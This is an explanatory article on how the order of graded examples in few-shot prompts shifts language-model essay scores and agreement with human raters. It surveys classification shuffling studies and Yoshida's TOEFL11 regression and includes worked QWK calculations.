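# How the order of graded examples biases language-model scoring

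## Graded examples in a prompt, and how their order can bias a score

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mark written work. Researchers and exam bodies have tried them on school essays and short answers, and AI developers use them to score the output of other models, a role called LLM judge. The prompt, the text that instructs the model, often includes a few pieces of work that people have already scored. Rearranging these examples can change the grade the model gives the same essay, even though their order should not matter. The last example often has the most influence.

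A short invented prompt of this kind might read:

> Score the new essay from 1 to 5 for how well it argues its case.
>
> Rubric: 5 = a clear position with specific support. 3 = a clear position with thin support. 1 = no clear position.
>
> Essay A: "School should start at nine. Teenagers fall asleep late, and absences at our school fell by a third after the change." Score: 5
>
> Essay B: "School should start at nine because students are tired, and being tired is bad." Score: 3
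>
> Essay C: "School starts at eight. Some people like mornings and some people do not." Score: 1
>
> New essay: "School should keep its early start. Parents have to get to work, and the primary school needs the buses at nine." Score:

The model continues the text from where the prompt ends, so the next thing it writes is the grade. Essays A, B and C are graded examples, which are texts shown in the prompt with the score a person gave them. Researchers also call them demonstrations, exemplars or shots, which is why a prompt with a few of them is called a few-shot prompt and one with none is called zero-shot.

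Much of this vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It showed that a model could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). This is called in-context learning, and its effect ends when the examples are removed. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. Essay graders use far fewer because essays are long. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, used three because earlier essay-scoring work had found that adding more examples helped less and less.

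### Why graders add examples

A rubric leaves a lot open to interpretation. "Thin support" could describe many of the essays in a class, and a marker who has seen one essay that earned a 3 and another that earned a 5 has a much better idea of what separates the scores. People who train human markers rely on this too. NCES's *Training Packets*, which describes how the US education statistics agency prepares its scorers, puts anchor papers straight after the scoring guide and before any practice. ETS (2010), the American testing company, describes raters studying sample responses that have already been scored, with the training centred on the reasons for each score. A graded example in a prompt often includes only the score, without the reasons for it.

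Graded examples can help a good deal. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) tested ChatGPT with two examples, one from the low end of the scale and one from the high end, and reports that its correlation with one human rater rose from 0.36 to 0.65 on one essay task and from 0.28 to 0.50 on another. With Meta's Llama, a single example lowered the correlation on the first task and slightly raised it on the second. Adding examples is therefore reasonable but not certain to help, and anyone who adds more than one has to put them in some order.

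### One sequence, read from left to right

A language model takes in its prompt as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and models of the GPT type build up their internal state from left to right. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason order can matter in *Calibrate Before Use*. If a prompt contains three graded essays in the order A, B, C, the model can draw on A when it processes B, but not on C. Swapping A and C therefore changes the model's internal representation of B, even though the text of B stays the same.

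Prompts also differ in what comes between the last example and the answer. Xiao and colleagues put the new essay after the graded examples, followed by a list of steps that asked for explanations before the scores. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, put the new essay first, then the rubric, then the examples, so only a line about the output format separated the last graded essay from the model's answer. The last example's position is therefore not quite the same in the two studies, and a comparison of their results has to account for this.

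### The biases and how to tell them apart

Several terms describe what can go wrong. In each case the bus essay from the invented prompt can serve as the illustration.

- An order effect is any change in the output caused only by rearranging the same examples. The bus essay gets a 4 when the examples run 1, 3, 5 and a 3 when they run 3, 1, 5.
- Recency bias is an order effect in which the output leans towards the score of the last example. The bus essay gets a 2 when the essay with a 1 comes last and a 4 when the essay with a 5 does.
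- Majority label bias is a lean towards the score that occurs most often among the examples, whatever their order. Three of four examples have a 3, and the bus essay gets a 3 it does not deserve.
- Anchoring is the pull of a score towards a number or graded text already in view. The prompt mentions that a first marker gave the bus essay a 5, and the model's own score creeps up.
- Assimilation and contrast describe direction. After a weak neighbour, the bus essay scores lower than it otherwise would (assimilation) or higher, because it looks good by comparison (contrast).

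The terms overlap. Recency bias is assimilation towards one particular neighbour, and anchoring can happen in a prompt with nothing to rearrange.

Recency bias and majority label bias are easy to confuse, because the last example also adds one to the count for its score. A test can separate them by keeping the same set of examples and changing only which one comes last. Suppose three graded essays have scores of 3, 3 and 5. Majority label bias pushes the model's grades towards 3 by the same amount in every order, so it can't explain a rise in grades when the order changes from 3, 5, 3 to 3, 3, 5. The last essay's topic, length and wording could also affect the grades, so a fair test repeats the swap with several different essays at each score.

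Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they named the majority and recency biases. They had a small version of GPT-3 label film reviews positive or negative. When the prompt gave two positive examples followed by two negative ones, the model leaned heavily towards "negative". With three positive examples followed by one negative, close to 90% of its answers were negative, so the last example outweighed the majority. Yoshida applied both definitions to essays, using the number of examples at each score for the majority and the score of the final example for recency.

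In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of the order of examples with the effect of the choice of examples. They shuffled fixed sets of examples and, separately, swapped in different sets while keeping the arrangement fixed. They found that shuffling changed accuracy almost as much as swapping did.

Whether a neighbouring example moves a score toward its own grade or away from it has to be tested, because studies of human markers have found both effects. In early experiments, college students showed a contrast effect, giving the same mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, studied 88 trained raters marking 67,500 essays in a live exam in a Chinese province. They found assimilation: the more high scores a rater had given among the previous nine essays,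 the higher the next score tended to be. Those raters were following their own earlier judgements, whereas the grades in a few-shot prompt are someone else's.

### Why the order should not matter

Each graded example records the score one essay received. When the examples are in no particular order, rearranging them leaves this information unchanged, a property statisticians call exchangeability. A teacher who shuffled her benchmark papers would have no reason to mark the next essay differently. The order would be informative if, for example, the papers ran from last year's to this year's and the grading standard had risen in between.

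Any of $n$ examples can go first, any of the remaining $n-1$ second, and so on, so there are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible orders. Three examples allow 6 orders, and eight allow 40,320. If three examples have different grades, each grade comes last in two of the six orders. Whoever writes the prompt picks one order, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. Listing the examples from best to worst looks tidy, but it always puts the lowest-scored example last, where it has extra influence.

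### A shift in scores and a loss of agreement

The order of the graded examples can shift the average grade, for example by lowering it when the last example is a weak essay. It can also change how closely the grades match those of human markers on individual essays. Testing programmes measure differences in the average and agreement on individual responses separately. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a Texas Education Agency report on machine scoring in state exams, uses the standardized mean difference for the average, which is the gap between the machine and human averages divided by the spread of the scores. For agreement, it uses quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and exact agreement, the share of responses on which both scores are identical.

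QWK compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that chance alone would produce if each grader kept the same totals for every grade. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, set out the standard formula:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(\ell-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got grade $i$ from the human and grade $j$ from the model. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance: the human's total for grade $i$ times the model's total for grade $j$, divided by the number of essays. The weight $w_{ij}$ is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the two grades, so a large miss is penalized far more than a small one. $\ell$ is the number of grades on the scale. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than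 chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose a human and a model each mark ten essays from 1 to 3. The counts are as follows, with the number expected by chance in brackets:

| | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 1 (0.3) | 2 (1.2) | 0 (1.5) | 3 |
| Human: 2 | 0 (0.4) | 2 (1.6) | 2 (2.0) | 4 |
| Human: 3 | 0 (0.3) | 0 (1.2) | 3 (1.5) | 3 |
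| Total | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

On a three-grade scale, a miss by one grade is weighted 1/4 and a miss by two is weighted 1. The model missed by one grade four times and never by two, so the observed penalty is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Chance would produce 4.8 misses by one grade (1.2 + 0.4 + 2.0 + 1.2) and 1.8 by two (1.5 + 0.3), for a penalty of 4.8 × 1/4 + 1.8 = 3. QWK is 1 minus the observed penalty divided by the chance penalty, which is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

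*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses the conventional bands for agreement: 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, and 0.8 or above is almost perfect. It cautions that the figure depends on how the scores are distributed. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that 0.70 is a common minimum in operational testing. Xiao and colleagues got an average of 0.34 from GPT-4 with a rubric alone and 0.47 after adding three graded examples. The change varied widely across their eight sets of essays, with one set rising from 0.34 to 0.73 and another falling from 0.37 to 0.33.

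The model in the worked example is lenient, with an average score of 2.4 compared with the human's 2.0. Suppose its prompt ends with an essay graded 3. Moving an essay graded 2 into last place then lowers four scores by one point each: one among the essays the human gave a 1, two among the 2s and one among the 3s. Moving an essay graded 1 into last place after that lowers four more scores in the same pattern.

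| Grade of the last example | Model's average | Exact matches | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 6 of 10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6 of 10 | 0.67 |

The average falls steadily. Agreement rises with the first downward shift, which cancels the leniency, and falls with the second because no leniency is left to cancel. The top and bottom rows have the same QWK, but their averages differ by 0.8 points on a scale that spans only two points. Comparing only the QWK of those two orders would therefore miss the effect of order.

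The algebra explains the pattern. Vaughn and Justice rewrite QWK without any tables, and their version rearranges to

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(h,m)}{\mathrm{var}(h) + \mathrm{var}(m) + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

where $h$ stands for the human scores, $m$ for the model's, and the bars for averages. If every score moves by the same amount, the covariance and the variances stay as they were, and only the squared gap between the averages changes. Any uniform shift towards the human average therefore raises QWK (as long as the two sets of scores are positively related), and any shift away from it lowers QWK.

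Language models do start out as lenient or harsh graders. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) tested openly available models and found that they consistently marked grammar and conventions lower than human raters did. Yoshida's results show that this starting bias can change the effect of example order. Without examples, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to score essays too high and the November 2023 version too low. Ending the prompt with a low-scoring essay raised QWK in the June version and lowered it in the November version. Yoshida proposes that the low-scoring essay pulled both versions' scores down, which corrected the first and made the second worse, though he adds that this does not account for all of his results.

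## Classification experiments that shuffle the examples

Two papers from 2021 showed that the order of the examples alone can change a language model's answers. Both tested text classification, in which the model picks a label from a short list, and both used GPT-3 when it was among the strongest models. Later studies tried longer prompts, newer models and harder tasks, and their results were more mixed.

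### The two studies from 2021

Zhao and colleagues tested shuffling with the same film reviews and the same small GPT-3 model (2.7 billion parameters) that they used to test recency bias. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Half of the test sentences are positive, so guessing gets about 50%.

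The paper also includes a prompt with only two examples, a negative review of a Disney sequel and a positive review of a quiet independent film. The model got 88.5% right with the negative review first and 51.3% with the order reversed.

Accuracy that close to 50% often means the model is giving nearly every review the same label. After three positive examples and a negative one, close to 90% of the answers were "negative". On a balanced test of 100 reviews, a model that answers this way can get all 50 negative reviews right but at most about 10 of the positive ones, which limits its accuracy to about 60%.

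The model may still be able to tell good reviews from bad ones. For one prompt that biased its answers towards "positive", Zhao and colleagues found that raising the cut-off from the usual 50% probability to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. Similarly, the lenient marker in the worked example on QWK gave scores that were too high overall but kept much of the ranking intact.

Examples before the last one also bias the model's answers. On a test of factual recall, with prompts such as "Obama was born in", the model repeated the answers from its four examples more often than it should have. The excess was 8.5 percentage points for the first example, 8.3 for the second, 14.3 for the third and 16.1 for the fourth.

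A few months later, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested more models and tasks: four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 on eleven classification datasets, mostly with four examples per prompt. They tested each model except the largest on five sets of examples, with each set in 24 orders. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, was expensive to run, so they tested it on two sets in 12 orders each. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) for three of the datasets.

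| Model (parameters) | Film reviews, two labels | Film reviews, five labels | Subjective or objective sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 29.0 ± 4.9 | 52.1 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 (0.3 billion) | 61.0 ± 13.2 | 25.9 ± 5.9 | 54.4 ± 7.9 |
| GPT-2 (0.8 billion) | 74.5 ± 10.3 | 34.7 ± 8.2 | 56.4 ± 9.1 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 41.7 ± 6.7 | 59.7 ± 10.4 |
| GPT-3 (2.7 billion) | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 35.3 ± 6.9 | 49.1 ± 2.9 |
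| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 54.4 ± 2.5 | 71.2 ± 7.3 |

Larger models were less sensitive to example order, but the problem remained. Order barely affected the largest GPT-3's accuracy on two-label film reviews, yet its accuracy still varied by 7.3 points when it had to separate subjective sentences from objective ones. The smallest GPT-2 varied by only 0.7 points on that second task because it was close to guessing in every order. A small spread therefore suggests robustness to order only when accuracy is well above chance.

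These spreads reflect both the order of the examples and which examples were chosen. To isolate order, Lu and colleagues also tested all 24 orders of a single set of four film reviews, two positive and two negative. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%.

Good orders did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. The correlation between the two sizes of GPT-3 was 0.05, so knowing the best order for one was practically useless for the other. The researchers also compared the patterns of labels alone, such as two positives followed by two negatives, and found none that was reliably good across models.

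This is consistent with recency bias. Two models could rank the patterns differently even if both were equally biased towards the last label, because the best label to end on depends on which way a model already leans, as with Yoshida's lenient and harsh versions of GPT-3.5.

Lu and colleagues found that most of the failing prompts produced very lopsided answers, as a bias towards one label would. Contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues' correction, raised average accuracy but left large differences between orders. Giving GPT-2 more examples also raised accuracy, but the spread between orders stayed large and sometimes grew.

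Lu and colleagues note that Jiachang Liu and colleagues, also in 2021, had instead concluded that order has little or no effect when each prompt contains the training examples most similar to the test item. That method selects examples from a full-sized training set, which someone with a handful of marked essays does not have.

### What a shuffle proves, and what accuracy hides

Shuffling is a strong test of whether order affects accuracy, because the examples, their labels, the test items and the model's weights all stay the same. In these classification tests, the researchers also compared the probabilities the model gave to each label instead of sampling words at random, so any change in accuracy comes from the order. Experiments on human markers can't isolate the effect of order this well, because a marker who has seen the benchmark essays once will remember them the second time.

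Getting from there to grading takes two more steps, and accuracy figures don't supply either of them.

Most of the labels in these experiments are unordered categories, such as sport or business for news stories and number or location for questions. An answer therefore cannot move part of the way from one label to another, as a grade can move from 4 to 3. The exception among Lu and colleagues' eleven datasets is the set of film reviews with five labels, which run from "terrible" through "okay" to "great". The order of the examples may well matter there too, but accuracy is the same whether a model answers "good" or "terrible" when the correct label is "great", so it does not show whether the answers moved towards the last example's label.

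Accuracy also hides the direction of the errors when there are only two labels. Suppose that an order ending on a negative example gets 60 of 100 reviews right. That could happen in at least two ways:

| | Positive reviews labelled correctly | Negative reviews labelled correctly | Total "negative" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards "negative" | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 90 | 60% |
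| Errors in both directions | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 | 60% |

Only the top row looks like recency bias. To tell the rows apart, a study has to count the answers themselves and compare orders that end on different labels. Zhao and colleagues did this, which makes their paper better evidence for a pull towards the end of the prompt than the wider survey by Lu and colleagues. (The finding sometimes gets garbled in later work. Li and colleagues describe it as over-reliance on early examples, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues reported.)

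*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) provides more direct evidence by examining which wrong answers models give. The prompts paired items with answers, such as people's names with sports, and the model had to reproduce the right pairing. Kim attributed 72.7% of the failures to recency bias and none to the model falling back on what it already knew. The nine models had at most 13 billion parameters, and recalling a pairing is simpler than judging an essay. Still, the result shows what kinds of errors the models made, which a range of accuracies does not.

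### Longer prompts and reasoning tasks

GPT-2 could take in only 1,024 tokens, which left little room for examples. Current models can fit hundreds of short examples, which helps with some tasks but not others.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced earlier findings that order matters less as the number of classification examples grows. They put the same set of examples in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the five. With Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 14B, two open models from Alibaba, the standard deviation was low on classification tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. On reasoning tasks, which included competition mathematics and questions about detective novels, it grew as they added examples, up to 128.

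The reasoning examples contained worked solutions, known as chains of thought, as well as answers. Chung and colleagues argue that a model learns a procedure from these solutions, so it matters whether each solution leads smoothly to the next. A long random list is more likely to contain abrupt jumps. They represented each example as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measured how sharply the path through the examples turned. Across random orders, accuracy tended to be lower when the turns were sharper (a correlation of about −0.55).

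Their own repeat of the experiment, with newly drawn examples, makes the rise look less regular. These are the standard deviations across five orders, in percentage points, with worked solutions taken from the dataset:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | Longest prompt (90 or 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
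| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Qwen2.5 14B shows a steady rise, but Qwen3 14B does not. Five orders are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, a range wide enough to cover most of the changes within a row. Reasoning models usually generate text with some randomness, so part of the spread might appear even if the same order were run five times.

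Llama's spread is too big to dismiss this way, and it depended heavily on who had written the solutions. When Llama had generated the example solutions itself, the spread with 32 examples fell from 8.08 points to 1.13, even though all those solutions ended in wrong answers. Chung and colleagues take the success of self-written examples as a sign that models learn best from reasoning they can easily follow.

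Few published shuffling tests cover the strongest commercial models. Chung and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. They gave it the same examples in two deliberately different orders, a smooth one with gentle turns and a jagged one with sharp turns. On geometry with 16 examples, it got 80.4% right with the smooth order and 72.7% with the jagged one. That 7.7-point gap shrank to 4.4 points with 32 examples and to about half a point with 64 and with 128. On number theory, the gap stayed at roughly 2 to 3 points throughout.

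A much stronger model than GPT-3 was still sensitive to order, at least when the researchers chose two orders for their contrast. Two random orders would probably produce a smaller difference. The geometry result also conflicts with the claim that order matters more in longer prompts, though it compares two constructed orders rather than the spread of results across random ones.

It is unclear which of these patterns should apply to essay grading. Having the model give only a score resembles classification with ordered labels, while having it explain first is somewhat like the reasoning tasks. In either case, a grader who shows the model three essays will get little of the stabilising effect of many examples.

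### Experiments that found little effect

In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) wanted to predict how useful each example in a prompt is. Their method ignored the order of the examples, so they checked whether order could safely be ignored. They tested Qwen3 8B with four examples, on film reviews and on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. They measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer more probability. Across random orders of the same examples, the standard deviation of the loss was about 11% of its average.

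That effect is small compared with the swings reported in 2021. If the average loss were 0.20, for example, losses within one standard deviation of it would put the typical probability of the right answer between about 80% and 84%.

However, average loss is poor at detecting bias towards one label. Suppose a model gives the right label 80% probability on every review, and a new order of examples makes it favour "positive". Its probability of "positive" rises from 80% to 85% on the good reviews and from 20% to 26% on the bad ones. The decrease in loss on good reviews offsets most of the increase on bad ones, so the average loss rises by only about 4%. Zhang and colleagues were not looking for this kind of bias, and they accept that order matters much more in mathematics with worked solutions.

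The other experiment that found almost no effect of order is closer to grading because its answers are numbers. Lee, Lin and Diao (2026), in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that accepts images, estimate people's ages and rate photographs. They trained a separate program to choose eight example images for each new image, then compared the order in which the program chose them with a random shuffle of the same eight. The table gives the average size of the error, in years for age and in rating points for the rest.

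| Task | Chosen order | Shuffled | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.05 | 6.51 | −8% |
| Aesthetic rating (1 to 10) | 0.98 | 1.04 | +6% |
| Attractiveness rating (1 to 5) | 0.67 | 0.53 | −21% |
| Image quality, ordinary photographs | 0.51 | 0.59 | +16% |
| Image quality, artificial distortions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% |

Lee and colleagues call the two columns nearly identical and conclude that the model is robust to reordering. That description is fair for the last row but too strong for attractiveness, where shuffling reduced the error by a fifth, and for ordinary photographs, where it increased the error by a sixth. Because the changes go in both directions, they support the narrower conclusion that the program had not learned an order that was better than a random one.

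The design would also miss much order sensitivity. Each test image got its own shuffle, so the figure in the "Shuffled" column averages over many orders. Ratings of individual photographs could vary widely from one order to the next while the average error barely changed. Rating the same photograph several times, with a high-rated example last and then with a low-rated one, would have been more informative.

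### Moving the whole block of examples

The position of the examples as a group also matters. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) kept five examples in a fixed order and placed the whole block at the start or end of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), or at the start or end of the user's message. At the end of the user's message, the examples came after the question they were supposed to help with. The study covered eight tasks and ten open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

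Moving the block of examples changed up to 45.5% of the answers from Qwen 1.5B, the smallest model, on a news classification task. Larger models' answers mostly changed less. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of the answers from Llama 3 3B and fewer than 10% of those from the 70B version. The paper gives the largest swing in accuracy as 20 percentage points in one place and 50 in another.

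Examples at the very start of the prompt gave the best accuracy on average, and examples after the question caused the most changes in answers. However, Qwen 72B did slightly better on school science questions when the examples came last, and Llama 3 70B did better with that position on arithmetic word problems.

The examples stayed in the same order, so this is not strictly an order effect. Moving the block also changes several things at once, including which part of the prompt the examples belong to and how far they are from the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the final example gains influence from being right before the model's reply.

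Yoshida placed the graded essays after the new one, which is close to the layout that Cobbina and Zhou found least stable. The effects of the last example in Yoshida's essay-scoring regression may therefore be larger than they would be if the graded essays came before the new one.

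## An essay-scoring experiment that varied the grade of the last example

Yoshida had six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score the same essays after every possible sequence of up to three examples graded high, medium or low. This let him estimate the effect of the last grade separately from the effect of the mix of grades. Ending on a high example instead of a low one raised GPT-3.5's scores by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but made almost no difference to GPT-4's.

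### Every sequence of three grades

The essays came from TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 essays that learners of English wrote on eight exam questions. Experts had rated each essay high, medium or low. Yoshida picked three essays at each level for each question, 72 in all. He used the June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024 versions of both models. He set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word.

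The rubric in the prompt ran from 1 to 5, but TOEFL11 records only the three levels, so Yoshida assigned the examples scores himself: 4 for high essays, 3 for medium and 2 for low. In a trial with 200 essays and the June version of GPT-3.5, these scores gave better agreement with the experts than 5, 3 and 1 or 4.5, 3 and 1.5. High and low examples were therefore always two points apart, and the main experiment did not test whether a wider gap would influence the scores more.

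There are 3 possible sequences of one example, 9 of two and 27 of three. Yoshida wrote three prompts for each of these 39 sequences, with different essays as examples, and one prompt with no examples, for a total of 118. (His abstract gives 119, but 118 prompts, 72 essays and six models produce exactly the 50,976 ratings he reports.)

He seems to have drawn the example essays separately for each sequence. If so, a prompt with grades in the order high, medium, low contained different essays from one in the order low, medium, high, and the experiment reordered the grades without keeping the essays fixed. Changing the essays along with the order adds noise, but it also means that the result doesn't depend on one unusual essay, since each grade came last in 27 different prompts.

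### Separating the last grade from the mix of grades

A prompt with one example can't show whether the model is following the last grade or the most common one, because they are the same. Yoshida therefore analysed only the 81 prompts with three examples. For each essay, he fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much each feature of the prompt adds to the score:

$$\frac{\text{score}}{5} = \alpha + \sum_{g} \beta^{\text{count}}_{g}\, z(n_g) + \sum_{g} \beta^{\text{last}}_{g}\, z(l_g)$$

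Here $g$ is the grade (high, medium or low), $n_g$ is the number of examples with that grade, and $l_g$ is 1 if the last example has that grade and 0 otherwise. The $z$ means that Yoshida standardized each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The intercept $\alpha$ is the essay's average score across the prompts, divided by 5.

| Sequence | Number high | Number medium | Number low | Grade of the last example |
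|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium, low | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low |
| Low, medium, high | 1 | 1 | 1 | High |
| High, high, low | 2 | 0 | 1 | Low |
| Low, high, high | 2 | 0 | 1 | High |

The first two sequences have the same counts but end in different grades, and so do the other two. The last-example coefficients come from comparisons like these and measure how much more a grade affects the score in last place than, on average, in the first two places. The regression doesn't separate the first place from the second, so it could miss a special influence of the first example.

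Only the differences between the three last-example coefficients are meaningful. Exactly one grade comes last in each prompt, so the three indicators always add up to 1, and adding the same number to all three coefficients would leave every predicted score unchanged. The same is true of the counts, which always add up to 3. Yoshida's published coefficients add up to zero within each group, apart from rounding, so each one can be read as a difference from the average of the three grades.

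### From coefficients to points

The table gives the last-example coefficients, averaged over the 72 essays. The final column is calculated from these coefficients; Yoshida does not report it.

| Model | High last | Medium last | Low last | High last instead of low, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.0123 | 0.0013 | −0.0136 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.0136 | 0.0037 | −0.0173 | 0.33 |
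| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.0150 | 0.0057 | −0.0207 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | −0.0035 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | −0.0013 | 0.0023 | −0.0010 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | −0.03 |

For the January version of GPT-3.5, the conversion works as follows:

1. A third of the sequences end on a high example, so the indicator for "high last" has a standard deviation of √(1/3 × 2/3), or about 0.471.
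2. Changing the indicator from 0 to 1 therefore moves the standardized variable by 1/0.471, or about 2.12.
3. Replacing "low last" with "high last" switches one indicator on and the other off. The predicted change is 2.12 × (0.0150 + 0.0207), or about 0.076.
4. Yoshida had divided the scores by 5, so multiplying by 5 gives 0.38 of a point.

The model's scores shifted by an average of 0.38 points, about a fifth of the two-point difference between the examples. If the model gave only whole-number scores, 38 essays in 100 moving by one point would produce this average. Every coefficient was zero for some essays, so others must have shifted by more than the average.

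A low last example had more influence than a high one. In the January version of GPT-3.5, ending on a medium example instead of a high one lowered scores by 0.10 points, and ending on a low one instead of a medium one lowered them by another 0.28. Listing the examples from best to worst would therefore have produced the lowest scores with that model.

The last example's effect of 0.38 applies to prompts with the same mix of grades. Replacing a low last example with a new high one also changes the mix, which reduces the total effect to 0.31 in the January version of GPT-3.5. With the last grade held fixed, each extra low example slightly raised that version's scores. Yoshida counts this as majority label bias because he uses the term for any effect of the counts, but a bias towards the majority grade would have lowered the scores. It looks more like contrast with the earlier examples. The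 other two versions of GPT-3.5 showed almost no difference between adding a high example and adding a low one.

### The same pull can help or hurt agreement

Yoshida ran a second regression with QWK in place of the score. He first collapsed the models' ratings into three levels, treating anything above 3 as high and anything below 3 as low. A drop in a rating from 5 to 4 therefore changed the average score but not QWK.

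All three versions of GPT-3.5 gave higher scores when the last example had a high grade, but QWK did not change in the same direction for all three. The QWK changes below use the same conversion as before, without the final multiplication by 5.

| Model | Scores without any examples | Change in QWK with high last instead of low |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Too high | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Too low | +0.10 |
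| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | Too many mediums | +0.06 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Fairly balanced | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Too low | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | Too low | +0.01 |

The first two rows fit Yoshida's explanation that a low last example corrects a lenient model and makes a harsh one harsher.

The January version fits less well. The coefficient for a low last example's effect on its QWK was only −0.0038 and not statistically significant, although Yoshida describes the effect as harmful. The results were clearer for a high last example, which raised QWK, and a medium one, which lowered it. If the model rates too many essays as medium, anything that spreads its ratings out may improve QWK, which would explain both results. But a low last example should then have helped too, by lowering some ratings.

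These differences are large enough to change which model looks best. With well-chosen examples, some versions of GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts more closely than some versions of GPT-4 did. The January version of GPT-4 did best with no examples. Examples chosen to suit one version could therefore have lowered agreement after an update, even though the model name stayed the same.

### Variation that the grades do not explain

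For the GPT-3.5 versions, the regression accounted for an average of 20% to 24% of the variation in an essay's score (R² of 0.20 to 0.24). With 81 ratings per essay, chance alone would give about 5%, so the grades of the examples did matter, but more than three-quarters of the variation came from something else. Yoshida did not analyse the content of the examples, but he suggests that their language may account for some of this. A low-scoring essay with many spelling mistakes might affect the next grade differently from one that is fluent but off topic.

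GPT-4's average coefficients were near zero, yet its average R² was 0.30, 0.14 and 0.26 in the three versions. The last grade may have raised some essays' scores and lowered others', so that the effects cancelled out in the average. GPT-4's scores for individual essays would then be less stable than the table of points suggests. Alternatively, the R² figures may be unreliable, because R² is undefined for an essay whose score never changes, and Yoshida does not explain how he handled such essays.

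The significance tests also deserve some caution. For the scores, Yoshida tested whether the average coefficient across the 72 essays differed from zero, which treats the essays as independent evidence. But all 72 were scored with the same 81 prompts. If the low-graded examples that happened to come last had an unusually strong influence on the model, every coefficient would shift together and the test would overstate the certainty. The QWK regression treats the prompts as the units instead, and it also showed a clear effect of the last grade in all three versions of GPT-3.5. The effect in GPT-3.5 is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the examples, though its exact size is less certain.

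Seventy-two essays are also few by current standards. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. A larger sample would allow separate estimates for weak, middling and strong essays. Yoshida's averages combine them, even though a borderline essay's grade is probably easier to change than a clear case's.

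### Newer models

OpenAI has since replaced all six models with much stronger ones. No later study appears to have used current models to repeat the controlled comparison of different grades for the last example. The closest controlled test of example order uses film reviews.

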